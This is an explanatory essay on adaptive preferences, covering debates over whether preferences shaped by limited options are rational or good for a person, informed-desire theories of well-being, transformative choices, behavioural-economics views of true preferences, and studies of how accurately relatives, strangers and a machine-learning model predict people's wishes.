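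In *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020), Eftekhari develops the idea into a reply to Dorsey, using the philosopher Donald Davidson's distinction between judging options in one respect and judging them overall. A woman on a diet may judge that the cake is the best option for taste, smell and every other quality of the food, and still decide against it because of her long-term plans. Whether an option is within reach can legitimately affect the overall judgement. Continuing to pursue something one can't get would often be silly, though Eftekhari allows that some people have good reasons to persist, because giving up would betray what they value most.

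On this account, people shouldn't let an option's unavailability change their view of its qualities or of how much those qualities matter. Eftekhari gives the example of a driver choosing between a car that uses little fuel and one with a more elegant interior. The driver has a long commute, so cares more about fuel. If the economical car is sold out, the driver should buy the other one. But the commute is as long as before, so the driver has no reason to start thinking that the interior matters more than fuel.

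The same goes for a woman who had no chance of going to school. She may reasonably say that it isn't worth continuing to long for it. But if she says that reading is dull and that she would have hated it, she has changed her mind about reading without learning anything about it. The diabetic who now prefers nuts to cake hasn't made this mistake, as long as she doesn't tell herself that cake tastes bad.

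This partly meets Dorsey's first test. It does not count against the trombonist's preference, if he came to love the instrument by playing it and can say what he loves about it. It is less certain to meet the second. Unavailability is a bad reason for thinking that reading is dull, but so is wanting to agree with one's friends or resenting a clever sister. Dorsey could say that the real fault is judging things for irrelevant reasons, and that adaptation is only a common example. Eftekhari also assumes that preferences ought to rest on reasons, which is plausible for cars and careers but less so for someone who used to like grapes best, now likes blackberries, and can only say that they taste nicer.

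Even if Eftekhari is right, an irrational preference may still be good to satisfy. In *A Choice Pump Argument for Adaptive Preferences*, Costella complains that philosophers confuse whether adaptive preferences are rational with what they contribute to well-being. A man may support a hopeless football team because he has persuaded himself, through poor reasoning, that it plays beautifully. If he has a wonderful time every Saturday, supporting the team still makes his life better.

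In *Disability, rationality, and justice*, Jessica Begon distinguishes adaptive preferences that are an unreliable guide to a person's well-being from those that are an unreliable guide to what justice requires. She thinks only the first kind are irrational. So an official could decide that Jayamma's acceptance of her wage shows nothing about whether the wage is fair, without suggesting that her reasoning is faulty.

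### The case for trimming one's desires

The Stoics and the Epicureans, two schools of ancient Greek philosophy, thought that people should fit their desires to their circumstances, because happiness depends on having desires one can fulfil. Breakey defends this idea and calls the process Hellenistic adaptation. A person drops a desire because holding it, in her situation, does not make her happier. She might do this through years of Stoic exercises, or by burning old photographs of a former partner and telling herself to get over him. Breakey also counts cases where she hardly notices what she is doing, as long as she is aware at some level that the pursuit is failing.

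Much of the argument is about how desires feel. Someone who wants what she can't have is anxious before she fails and disappointed afterward. The wanting itself can be unpleasant, like an itch, and it takes time and effort she could have spent on her other desires. Epictetus, a Stoic teacher born into slavery, said that anyone who wants what other people can give or withhold has made them his masters. A clerk who has stopped wanting a promotion has less to fear from his manager.

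Breakey distinguishes adapting one's preferences from several other changes that people confuse with it. The fox in the fable goes further, because he also forms a false belief about the grapes. Other people keep the desire but suppress it with scorn, so it returns quickly when the lover or the promotion becomes available. Some come to believe that what they want is morally wrong. Others conclude that nothing they do will help or that their happiness doesn't count, and Breakey puts Vasanti in this group. She put up with the beatings but still hated them, so she hadn't adapted her preferences. The Epicureans despised that kind of submission, and in Cicero's account an Epicurean calls it pitiable to bear pain "abjectly and feebly".

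If well-being is largely a matter of feeling content, Breakey's case is strong, but it depends on the person being right about what is out of reach. Epictetus described girls who learn from the age of fourteen that men value them only for giving pleasure, and so put all their hopes in their looks. Breakey counts this as a mistake, because the girls don't know what other chances of happiness they have. Evidence from field experiments suggests that such mistakes are common. Before the documentary screenings in Doba, a Stoic might have advised the farmers to be satisfied with what they had, which would have been wrong for many of them. Breakey points out, though, that the Stoics told people to take their satisfaction from acting well, whether or not they succeeded, so a Stoic farmer could still buy a water pump and stay calm if it broke.

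### The pilot who could take a pill

Breakey's argument concerns desires that a person can't fulfil. It is harder to say what people should do when they could either get what they want or stop wanting it. In *A Theory of Prudence* (2021), Dorsey describes Faith, an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can either take the last set of tests and become one, or take a pill that will make her permanently prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey accepts that she would be equally well off either way, but thinks taking the pill would be imprudent, meaning a mistake from the point of view of her own interests.

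Dorsey's reason is that Faith will want life as a pilot only if she takes the pill, so satisfying that desire can't be a reason to take it. She already wants to be an astronaut, whatever she decides to do, and that does give her a reason.

In *From the Perspective of Prudence*, Heathwood (2024) replies that the two courses are equally prudent. If Faith would be just as well off being a pilot, it is hard to see how she could have a self-interested reason not to be one. Heathwood suspects that we side with Dorsey because we dislike mind-altering pills, because Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for so long, and because going into space seems a greater achievement. The last reason is not available if well-being depends only on a person's attitudes.

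Heathwood therefore removes them. Suppose that Faith would come to prefer being a pilot if she thought about it a little longer. Dorsey's principle seems to imply that she should stop thinking, which is strange advice. Another example is Riesen, who has to paint his new house white or grey and has never cared about house colours before. He prefers white now, but with more thought he would prefer grey, and he will always be glad of whichever he picks. Surely it doesn't matter to his interests what he does.

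Heathwood's last case is Steven, who will live in Fargo, North Dakota, for the rest of his life. Because he has major depression, he doesn't care about the weather, or even about whether he will later live in a climate he likes. Either of two drugs would cure him completely. One would also make him prefer cold weather, and the other warm weather. Fargo is cold, so he should obviously take the first. But he will want cold weather only if he takes that drug, and if Dorsey is right, a desire that depends on a choice can't count in favour of that choice.

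Steven's case is a serious problem for Dorsey's principle as it stands. A defender could instead say that desires created by a choice count, but less than the ones a person already has. On this view, Steven should take the drug that suits Fargo, and Faith still has more reason to become an astronaut. Riesen would have a slight reason to stop thinking and buy white paint, which is odd but not absurd. So Heathwood has a good argument against ignoring such desires, but not a decisive one against giving them less weight.

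Another view that favours the astronaut's life comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Heathwood quotes. Sidgwick suggests that a person's future good is what he would *now* want if he could foresee and vividly imagine all the consequences. Faith wants to be an astronaut now, so on this view that life is better for her, and prudence need not conflict with well-being. But the view is much less help to people who have already adapted. If Clara pictured an independent life in full detail and still wanted the one she has, then by Sidgwick's standard staying would be better for her.

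Faith's case is an easy one for Heathwood's conclusion, because nobody would pity her for remaining a pilot. A pill that would make Vasanti content with being beaten is a harder test. It would have to change more than her view of marriage, because otherwise she would still want the pain and fear to stop. If it replaced all those desires with equally strong ones that her marriage fulfilled, a consistent desire theorist would have to say that the pill was as good for her as leaving. Many people will take that as proof that the theory is false. A desire theorist can reply that we can hardly imagine such a person and keep picturing the real Vasanti, who minds being beaten. The theorist can also say that a husband who beats his wife wrongs her even if a pill has made her content. Neither reply gives people who already accept Nussbaum's list a reason to change their minds.

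### Before and after

Much of the disagreement concerns when one asks what is good for a person. A transformative experience, which changes what a person values, may give someone an adaptive preference. Terlazzo argues that getting what the person now prefers can then be better for her than getting the alternative. But before that experience, it might have been better for her to have a different one and come to want something else.

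Suppose that at eighteen a woman could either train as a nurse or marry and stay at home. Her father won't pay for the training, so she marries. By forty she loves running the household and has lost all interest in nursing. The numbers here are invented, with higher ones for better lives:

- trains at eighteen and grows to love nursing: 9
- marries at eighteen and grows to love her home: 7
- marries at eighteen, then has to leave home for nursing college at forty: 4

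At forty she is better off staying, since staying gives her 7 and leaving would give her 4. She still lost something at eighteen, when she could have had 9. A visitor who finds her happy at forty may be right that she should stay but wrong to conclude that her father did her no harm.

Terlazzo thinks that both claims can hold on most theories of well-being that philosophers defend. The claim about staying is easy to accept on a desire theory, and even objective theories often count getting what one wants as a good. The claim about the loss needs more support. If nursing and housekeeping would have fulfilled equally strong desires, a desire theorist who agrees with Heathwood should rate the two lives equally. That theorist would have to find some difference between the lives to show that the woman lost anything. Perhaps the housewife wants her life less strongly than the nurse would have wanted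 hers, or has other wants that she can't afford to satisfy. An objective theorist can also point to the education she missed.

The mother's contentment at forty is no reason to refuse her daughter training as a nurse. Breakey argues that adapted preferences are good reasons for a person to accept or refuse what happens to her, but poor reasons for deciding what opportunities other people should have. The mother stopped wanting to be a nurse because it had become impossible for her. If she now says that nursing is no life for any woman, she has made the same mistake as the fox who called the grapes sour because he couldn't reach them, and her daughter shouldn't rely on her judgment.

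## Is there a fact about what a person would want with better options?

A neighbour who hears the mother call nursing no life for a woman might say that deep down she still wants to be a nurse. The mother can honestly deny it, because she lost interest years ago. The neighbour probably means that the mother would want to be a nurse if her father had paid for the training, or if someone now showed her what the work is like. People who claim to know what someone really wants are usually claiming to know what she would want under better conditions. The neighbour may be wrong about that, or there may be no fact to be wrong about, because better conditions could have led the mother to want any of several things.

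### Desires that survive the facts

Suppose a woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but the two are badly suited and the marriage would fail. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, uses this case to explain why informed desires might matter more than present ones. The woman wants the marriage she imagines, which isn't the one she would get. If she still wanted to marry him knowing what the marriage would really be like, her desire would more truly be for the actual marriage. Sobel thinks this is what people mean when they say they didn't "really" want something.

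In 1979 the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test in which a person brings the relevant facts to mind, repeatedly and as vividly as she can, and sees which of her desires survive. For example, a woman might dread a factory job because her mother told her that foremen hit the workers. If she learns that nobody hits workers at this factory, and thinks of that whenever the dread returns, the dread may fade, in which case Brandt would call it irrational. If the dread remains after she has taken in everything relevant, it passes the test, wherever it came from.

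Peter Railton, another American philosopher, saw that an informed person's wishes for herself could be a poor guide for her uninformed self, because learning so much would change her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose fully informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. A hard mathematical problem would please that self but do nothing for the labourer. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want the *actual* self to want, in his actual situation. The informed self may have learned to love fine wine, but as an adviser he tells the labourer to save his money, because he knows the labourer wouldn't enjoy the wine enough to justify the price.

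Shemmer points out that this adviser needs some standard for adjusting his own tastes to the labourer's. That standard can't be what is good for the labourer, because the adviser's advice was supposed to determine that.

The philosopher David Enoch asks a more basic question. If wanting a thing is what makes it good for someone, why correct her wants at all? A new battery can make a watch more accurate only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Enoch suspects that philosophers who correct people's desires likewise already believe in a right answer that doesn't depend on desire. Sobel replies that there is something independent to get right, namely what each option would be like. For example, people who run ice-cream tests can have the taster rinse between flavours, and can vary the order in case toothpaste spoils whichever comes first, without any prior view about which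 flavour the taster ought to like.

### Can one person know every life?

If this is why informed desires count, the informed person needs what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast", emotional as well as intellectual, of how each option would turn out. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that theories of this kind are unworkable. In one of his examples, a woman would have to experience each of her possible first kisses to know what they would all be like, but after one, the others would no longer be first kisses.

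Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also doubted that anyone could be fully informed. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the article, explains this doubt by contrasting ways of life with ice cream flavours. Someone can try liquorice and then peach without becoming a different sort of person. But she has to be sensitive to other people's feelings to appreciate a life of sympathy, and numb to them to appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would have to change character so completely that she might have no personality left on which to base a preference.

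In *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post that reconstructs Sobel's argument, the blogger Gwern considers two ways a person could live the lives one at a time. If she remembers each life when she starts the next, she can't live the later ones as a newcomer would. If she forgets each life before the next begins, every experience is fresh, but someone then has to decide how to combine the judgements she made from inside the different lives.

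Gwern's main reply is that Sobel demands a judge who never errs, which no ethical theory can supply. Norlin likewise thinks Rosati has shown that the ideal adviser is puzzling rather than impossible. They may be right in practice, since we can decide whether a woman should leave a violent husband without comparing every possible first kiss. But even a person who makes no mistakes may want different things depending on which experience comes first.

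### School first or travel first?

Salma, a hypothetical nineteen-year-old, has hardly ever left her family's house. An aunt offers to pay for two years at a teachers' college and two years travelling with a cousin who trades cloth, in whichever order Salma likes.

If she goes to college first, she finds she likes explaining things to children and living where people know her. She enjoys the journey afterwards, but she misses the classroom and comes back to teach. If she travels first, she gets used to bargaining with strangers and deciding each morning where to go next. College then feels cramped, and when it ends she returns to the cloth trade. Either way, by twenty-three she has spent two years at college and two years travelling, and her wants have settled.

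| | Best | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| College first | teaching | trading cloth | staying at home |
| Travel first | trading cloth | teaching | staying at home |

Salma's uncle says she really wants to teach. She would prefer teaching if she went to college first, but trading if she travelled first. Neither preference would rest on a missed fact or a reasoning mistake that would let him dismiss it. If she became a teacher, he could tell her that she would have preferred trading had she started with it, but she would have no more reason to quit teaching than the trombonist has to take up the cello.

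He might say the right order is the one Salma would choose. That respects her decision, but at nineteen she may choose college only because her aunt mentioned it first. It would be strange if her real desires for the rest of her life depended on that.

The two women do agree that staying at home is worst. A commenter on Gwern's post proposes that when some of a person's informed selves recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives are incomparable for her. We can turn this into a rule. Write x ≻ᵢ y for "informed self i ranks x above y". Then Salma would definitely prefer x to y under better conditions only if

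x ≻ᵢ y for every informed self i.

By this rule, she would prefer teaching or trading to staying at home, but there is no answer to which of the two she would prefer.

The answer now depends on which informed selves we include. Suppose that thieves rob Salma on her first journey, she falls ill, and she goes home for good, convinced that her family was right to keep her there. If we include that Salma, even staying at home no longer has a definite place in the ranking. The uncle may object that such an unlucky trip isn't a fair trial of travelling, but by the same standard he should also ask whether the college was unusually pleasant.

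### Advice from a stranger

Even if all of Salma's informed selves agreed, she might not care what they thought. As Norlin explains Rosati's argument, an adviser who fully understood how a tactless woman's remarks hurt her friends would have to feel for those friends. But if the woman lacks that sympathy, she may not care what the adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it. Similarly, the cloth trader haggles with strange men and sleeps in boarding houses, and Salma at nineteen could ask why she should live as that woman would like her to.

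This is awkward because philosophers turned to desires partly to avoid imposing an outside standard on anyone. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds it appealing that a person's good depends on something in her, because otherwise she may wonder why she should take an interest in it. The more the informed self differs from her, the weaker this advantage becomes.

Rosati allows that an informed self can have authority if it addresses the concerns that made the person want a wider view. If Salma has been wondering whether she could cope outside the house, the trader can tell her that she would. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, adds that a person's ideals are part of what moves her, even when they conflict with her other motives. A timid Salma who wishes she were braver therefore has some reason of her own to listen to the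 trader.

Shemmer builds a similar requirement into Railton's theory. Suppose a man's informed self has undergone a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The informed self would like the man to convert too, but can't give a reason that the man, as he is, ought to accept. Shemmer thinks the informed self should recommend only desires he could justify to the man, or at least to somebody the man has good reason to trust. Such a justification is easy to give when the man is about to drink petrol thinking it is gin, since he wants to stay alive.

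But Shemmer then finds that the adviser can't recommend vanilla ice cream to a woman who has only ever eaten chocolate, unless vanilla serves some goal she already has. He considers the reply that she would prefer vanilla if she tried it, but answers that on a desire theory, the adviser's preference makes vanilla good for the adviser, and the actual woman doesn't have that preference. He accepts that this conflicts with what most people think is good for them, and treats the conflict as a problem for the theory.

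Sobel's view is more believable here. He says that if someone would like butter pecan ice cream if she tried it, it already suits her, even though she doesn't want it yet, and that telling her "try it, you might like it" isn't alienating. This seems right about ice cream because trying it leaves the rest of the person unchanged. His view is less convincing about Salma's trading life because she would have to become quite a different person before that life suited her.

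Other people's informed selves may be too similar to their actual selves. The philosopher Anita Superson argued in 2005 that tests of informed desire don't rule out deformed desires, such as a woman's wish to be subservient. Babbitt made a similar point about the Deferential Wife, and it may apply to Clara too. If she believes that a wife matters less than her husband, she could learn exactly how much money he controls and still want him to decide.

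Superson therefore adds a condition, inspired by Kant, that the person must appreciate her own equal worth. This would probably change Clara's answer, but the observer has brought in a moral belief that Clara doesn't share. I think the belief is true, and it may be a good reason to object to how her community treats wives, but it doesn't show that Clara wanted equality all along. An observer who says she *would* want it if she saw herself as an equal should add that she would first have to change her mind about something important to her.

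### Glad either way

A person facing a large decision can't avoid these difficulties by asking herself what she wants. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches a person something she couldn't have learned otherwise, or changes what she cares about. Having a first child usually does both.

In ordinary decision theory, a person lists the ways an action might turn out, multiplies the probability of each by its utility, and adds up the results:

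expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

In standard decision theory, a person should choose the action with the highest expected utility. *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014) explains Paul's objection with Vegemite, a salty Australian spread. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite doesn't know what eating it would be like, so she can't assign a utility to eating it. She can find out by taking a small bite, but Salma has no similar way to learn what twenty years in the cloth trade would be like before she chooses.

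Salma could ask people who have already left home. They can tell her a lot about the work and the loneliness, and if nearly all of them were miserable, she should take that seriously. Their answers are less useful where leaving changes people's values. Suppose we use invented numbers to score a life outside and a life at home, first by the values Salma would hold at forty if she left and then by those she would hold if she stayed.

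| | Life outside | Life at home |
|---|---|---|
| By the values she would have after leaving | 8 | 3 |
| By the values she would have after staying | 4 | 7 |

If she leaves, she will be glad she did, because by then she will value the life outside at 8 and the life at home at 3. If she stays, she will be glad of that too. So her aunt may be right to say "you'll thank me", but Salma's grandmother could say the same about keeping her in. The scores come from two women with different values, and nobody has shown that they use the same scale, so an 8 from one may not mean more than a 7 from the other. Rosati mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who defends the old view that comparing utilities within one life raises the same problem as comparing them between people.

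The woman who left knew life at home only as a girl, never as a forty-year-old with daughters and some say in the family's affairs, so having seen both kinds of life may not make her the better judge. People also grow attached to whatever they end up with. If the trader has a son by a man she met on the road, she will be very glad she went, but if she had stayed, she would be just as glad of the children she had at home. The free-choice experiments suggest that choosing the life herself could also make her like it a little more.

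Sometimes a person would regret any choice he made. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist imagines someone who will prefer being single if he marries and will prefer being married if he doesn't. Asking which choice he would be glad of doesn't help him decide.

Judging Salma's choice only by her present values would be too conservative. *The Desire Machine* argues that by this standard almost any change of desire is a mistake, because a person is less likely to bring about something she has stopped wanting. It would even be a mistake to outgrow the ambitions we had at five. Judging only by later values is worse. The desire machine makes people want everything that actually happens, so anyone who steps inside will approve of having done so, even though she will slide into lethargy because she no longer wants anything to change.

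The paper's solution is to give satisfied desires more weight when what the person desires is worth wanting. This explains what is wrong with the machine, but it also means that what is good for a person no longer depends only on her desires. Two good lives could also be equally worth wanting, which would leave Salma's case unresolved.

People's later satisfaction with a choice is more informative when those who chose otherwise regret it. If women who leave are happy that they left, and most of those who stayed wish they had gone, both groups favour leaving. The satisfaction of those who left is also more informative if they could go back. Even then, they may have been more adventurous to begin with, so their satisfaction doesn't show how a cautious woman would fare.

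### Mugs, snacks and the rational person inside

Economists have had a similar argument about much smaller decisions. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and said at what prices they would sell it. Both groups faced the same choice between leaving with a mug and leaving with money, but the choosers valued the mug at a median of $3.12 and the sellers at $7.12. Losing a mug apparently feels worse than failing to get one, which explains the difference but doesn't show how much a mug is really worth to anyone.

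In a study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. The apple isn't necessarily a person's true preference and the chocolate bar a mistake, even if it seems silly to choose next week's snack based on this afternoon's hunger.

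Many behavioural economists nevertheless look for true preferences underneath such choices. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler discuss a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. They want its director to make customers better off by the customers' own standards, which requires knowing what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this approach treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that the economists study the shell but simply assume the agent inside has consistent preferences.

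To test the assumption, Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He is otherwise just like Joe, an ordinary man who is more likely to take the cream cake when it is at the front. They ask whether SuperReasoner would be equally likely to take the cake wherever it stood. He knows everything about cake and can resist it if he has a reason to. But if he likes both cake and being healthy, it isn't obvious that intelligence alone would determine how much he wants a slice at that moment. He too might be more likely to take it when it is at the front.

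Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. When several companies sell the same electricity, people who choose a more expensive tariff because the price lists are confusing would rather have paid less. An analyst can identify this mistake by comparing prices, but has no similar way to check whether choosing cake is a mistake.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that economists don't need to assume an inner rational agent. They can require that preferences be reasonably consistent and rest on accurate information, without claiming that people already have a complete set of such preferences. *The Econ within or the Econ above* contains a related proposal, that preferences can be rational because of how they fit together, whatever process produced them. Fumagalli also cites experiments in which people who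 noticed that their choices were circular were willing to revise them. Hausman defended his own version of the approach, but Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered in *'On the Econ within'* that he was still implicitly relying on an inner rational agent.

Fumagalli's best example is a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They count one option as better for a person only if she never chooses the other when both are available, however the options are displayed and whatever the time of day. The analyst can first discard choices she made under a demonstrable misunderstanding. If her remaining choices conflict, the analyst leaves the question open.

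This is close to the rule for Salma's informed selves, with ways of presenting a choice in place of ways of growing up. Suppose one student would value the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller. At $2 he is better off with the mug, at $10 he is better off with the money, and at $5 there is no answer about which is better for him. So this defence answers the objection about the inner agent, but only by accepting that some questions about what a person truly prefers have no answer.

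### When the answer is definite enough

Many questions about poor people's wants are more like the $2 mug than the $5 one. "What would Jayamma want in a different life?" is too vague to answer, because there are thousands of different lives. "Would she take the men's wage for the work she does now?" is much more definite, because an observer can say exactly what would change. Jayamma could use the money for things she already wants, such as food for her children, so it is hard to think of a fair way of making the offer that would lead her to refuse. Vasanti's case is clearer still, if Baber is right that she always preferred a safe home to a violent one. The observer only has to ask what she would do if she knew she could have a safe home.

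An observer should therefore describe the better conditions before predicting what a person would want under them. He should then ask whether the prediction would hold if she heard about the option from someone else, tried it in a different season or had some other new experience first. Agreement across these cases is weak evidence if he chose them to get the answer he wants. Every graduate of a strict re-education camp might praise the government, but that wouldn't show what they had really wanted beforehand. Murphy (1999) rejects theories based on hypothetical desires but allows that a more modest information requirement might avoid Sobel's and Rosati's objections. Norlin suggests requiring only that a person know as much as she is capable of knowing. For most practical questions, it is enough that she knows the main facts, has had a fair chance to try the option and isn't frightened of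 anyone.

By these standards, there may be no answer about whether Clara would want an equal marriage. Depending on how she was shown other lives, she might come to want such a marriage or grow fonder of the life she has. An observer could still be confident that she would like a doctor nearby or her own money for emergencies, if she would want these whether or not she changed her mind about marriage. Salma's aunt can likewise have good reason to think that Salma would rather go out into the world than stay at home, without knowing whether she would become a teacher or a trader.

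## How accurate are outside judges of a person's wants?

Salma's aunt may be right about what her niece wants, but many confident relatives have been wrong about such things. Researchers can measure how often outsiders are wrong by asking them to predict what a person will say, choose or feel, then finding out from the person and counting how often the two agree. How well people predict their own reactions also matters, because an outsider who is wrong a third of the time is still worth listening to about something the person herself gets wrong half the time.

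### Predicting one's own feelings

People often misjudge how a change will affect them. According to Time magazine, they tend to overestimate how unhappy they will be after becoming disabled or missing a promotion, and how happy they will be after winning a prize, starting a romance or taking revenge. In the experiments by Sjåstad and his colleagues, people who had just failed a practice test underestimated how much pleasure they would get from success. So a woman who says that a factory job would make her miserable, or wouldn't make much difference to her, could easily be wrong.

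*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) tested whether a stranger's reaction to an event could help people predict their own. Women at a university predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute "speed date" with a male student, then reported how much they had enjoyed it. Some based their prediction on information about the man, while others knew only how another student had reacted to a date with him. Those who knew only the other student's reaction made more accurate predictions. The result was the same when 88 students predicted how they would feel about an evaluation by a peer. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* puts the improvement at 30 to 60 per cent. Yet both the participants and independent judges thought that information about the event would be the better guide.

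In the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert concluded that another person's enjoyment of an experience is a better guide to whether you will enjoy it than anything you could learn about the experience itself. This is a broad conclusion to draw from two short experiments, one of which compared the predictions of only 25 people. But the result makes sense if students at the same university have similar reactions.

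The stranger in these experiments reported how she felt about her own date rather than judging anyone else's wants, and the next woman could use the report because the two were alike. A woman wondering about the factory should therefore talk to someone from a similar home who already works there. The labour organiser lacks this advantage if he has never done the job, however much he has read about it. Even the factory worker's report may be less useful than the student's report about her date, because several years of paid work might change what a person cares about in a way that a five-minute date won't. Both experiments were also about enjoyment, and someone can dislike a job but still want it for the wage.

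### Relatives at the bedside

When a patient can't speak for herself, doctors often ask a relative to decide. In many countries he is supposed to work out what she would have decided, rather than choose what he would prefer or even what he thinks is best for her. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* calls this the "Counterfactual question". Salma's uncle faced a similar question, but the patient could perhaps have answered this one herself a month earlier.

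Researchers test how accurately relatives judge a patient's wishes by studying patients who can still speak for themselves. They describe a situation, such as a coma with little hope of recovery, and ask the patient whether she would want a certain treatment. Separately, they ask the relative what the patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) combined 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who decide on a patient's behalf. The surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them, or when the two had discussed her wishes beforehand.

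*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance. That is too harsh if chance means tossing a coin, which would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. But a coin is an easy rival to beat. Suppose 65 out of 100 patients want a treatment. Someone who has never met them can say "yes" every time and be right 65 per cent of the time. Let a be a judge's accuracy and b the accuracy of giving everyone the commonest answer. The share of the guesser's errors that the judge eliminates is

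(a − b) / (1 − b).

A judge who is right 68 per cent of the time makes 36 per cent fewer errors than someone who always guesses the more common preference if patients are evenly split, but only about 9 per cent fewer if 65 per cent of patients share that preference. Since the 68 per cent is an average over many scenarios, it doesn't show how much knowing the patient improved the relatives' predictions. In some scenarios, relatives may have done little better than a stranger guessing from a survey.

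Patients also change their minds, so a wife who correctly remembers what her husband wanted two years ago may be wrong about what he wants now. The same article cites a review by Auriemma and colleagues, in which roughly 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to predict.

### Deciding for a stranger

A surrogate at least tries to put the patient's wishes before his own. Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021), in *What Motivates Paternalism?*, studied people who could decide which options a stranger would have. In 2018, 303 "choice architects" came to a laboratory in Cologne and looked at sets of payments, part to be paid that day and part six months later. They could remove any options they liked before the stranger chose, as long as they left at least one. In this example, taking money early is expensive:

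| Paid today | Paid in six months | Total | Choice architects who removed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €15 | €15 | 5% |
| €2 | €9 | €11 | 15% |
| €4 | €2 | €6 | 31% |

The choice architects could have given advice instead, either by writing a message or by marking an option as a bad idea. Many removed options anyway, though 38 per cent never did in the main part of the experiment. Most of those who did meant well. In 65 per cent of the cases where they removed something, they said the smaller set was better for the stranger. In 26 per cent they said it was worse, which suggests some people were confused, careless or unkind.

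To test whether the choice architects were protecting the stranger from the temptation of immediate cash, Ambuehl and colleagues delayed all the payments by a week. The choice architects removed about as many options as before, so they seem to have disapproved of impatience in general.

The choice architects did take a stranger's feelings into account when they knew them. They let a stranger who said he was impatient and happy that way take more money early than one who said he was impatient and often regretted it. Without such information, they had to guess, and their guesses resembled their own preferences. Several days earlier, they had made their own choices between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. Among those who restricted strangers, the most patient allowed about €1 less early money than the least patient.

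Ambuehl and colleagues found that people hold others to the standards they want to live by themselves, which they call ideals-projective paternalism. The opposite pattern, mistakes-projective paternalism, would have people trying to save others from the mistakes they make themselves. A man who spends his wages too fast and wishes he didn't might try to stop others from doing the same, so impatient people would set the strictest limits.

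The experiment can show that the patient people were wrong about what strangers would choose, but not that they were wrong about whether patience is a better way to live, which is a matter of values. Ambuehl and colleagues paid the choice architects for accurate guesses about strangers' choices, but the architects' guesses were still biased towards what they would have done themselves. The most patient expected strangers to take about €1.30 less in early money than the least patient expected. As a result, 30 per cent of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their limits would affect, compared with 9 per cent of the least patient quarter.

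The participants in the Cologne experiment were dealing with small sums and had plenty in common. An official with a salary and savings has much less in common with a woman who needs cash for medicine today. If he also assumes that she is much like him, he will probably make larger mistakes, although the experiment didn't test that.

### Judging a woman who stays

Philosophers who write about adaptive preferences usually rely on their own judgement of cases like Vasanti's. In *Adaptive Preferences: An Empirical Investigation of Feminist Perspectives* (2023), Chakrabarty, Feiertag and colleagues instead asked members of the public to judge a story about a woman who endures domestic violence. People often thought her attitude had adapted to her situation, but they also tended to see it as rational, free and a reflection of who she was. Some blamed her for what was happening. The answers varied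 with people's gender and politics, but not with the culture in which the story was set.

These answers fit Baber and Narayan better than they fit theories that treat such a woman as irrational or lacking autonomy. Narayan had complained of observers who see women in other cultures as dupes, and the answers showed no sign of that. But people who respected the woman's reasoning did not always sympathize with her. Someone who believes she freely chose to stay may find it easier to think she brought the violence on herself.

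The study examines how people judge, but it can't measure their accuracy because the woman is fictional and nothing beyond the story settles whether she is free or what she wants. The influence of gender and politics still gives some reason for caution. If two observers read the same story and disagree because one is conservative and the other isn't, at least one of them has based part of their judgment on something other than the woman.

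### Machines as judges

Because relatives predict patients' wishes so poorly, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed replacing or supplementing their guesses with a statistical prediction. A computer would learn from large surveys which treatments different kinds of people want, then predict what a particular patient would have wanted. Starke and colleagues tried this in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data from 1,811 people in a Swiss survey of older adults to predict whether each person would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart and breathing stopped.

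Researchers built three models to predict what people wanted. One used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and a third added more about the person's own preferences. They trained each model on four-fifths of the people and tested it on the rest, repeating this until everyone had been in the test group. The best model was correct 70.6 per cent of the time. All three, even the one that used only demographic facts, were more accurate than the people's own partners.

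The model relied on how similar people had answered, much as the student relied on another student's reaction, so its accuracy doesn't mean that it knew these people better than their partners did. This method works well where similar people want similar things, but it is a problem where they have all adapted to the same hardship. A model trained on what women at brick kilns say about their wages would predict that Jayamma accepts hers. It could be right about nearly every woman at the kiln without showing whether any of them would want more if their lives were better.

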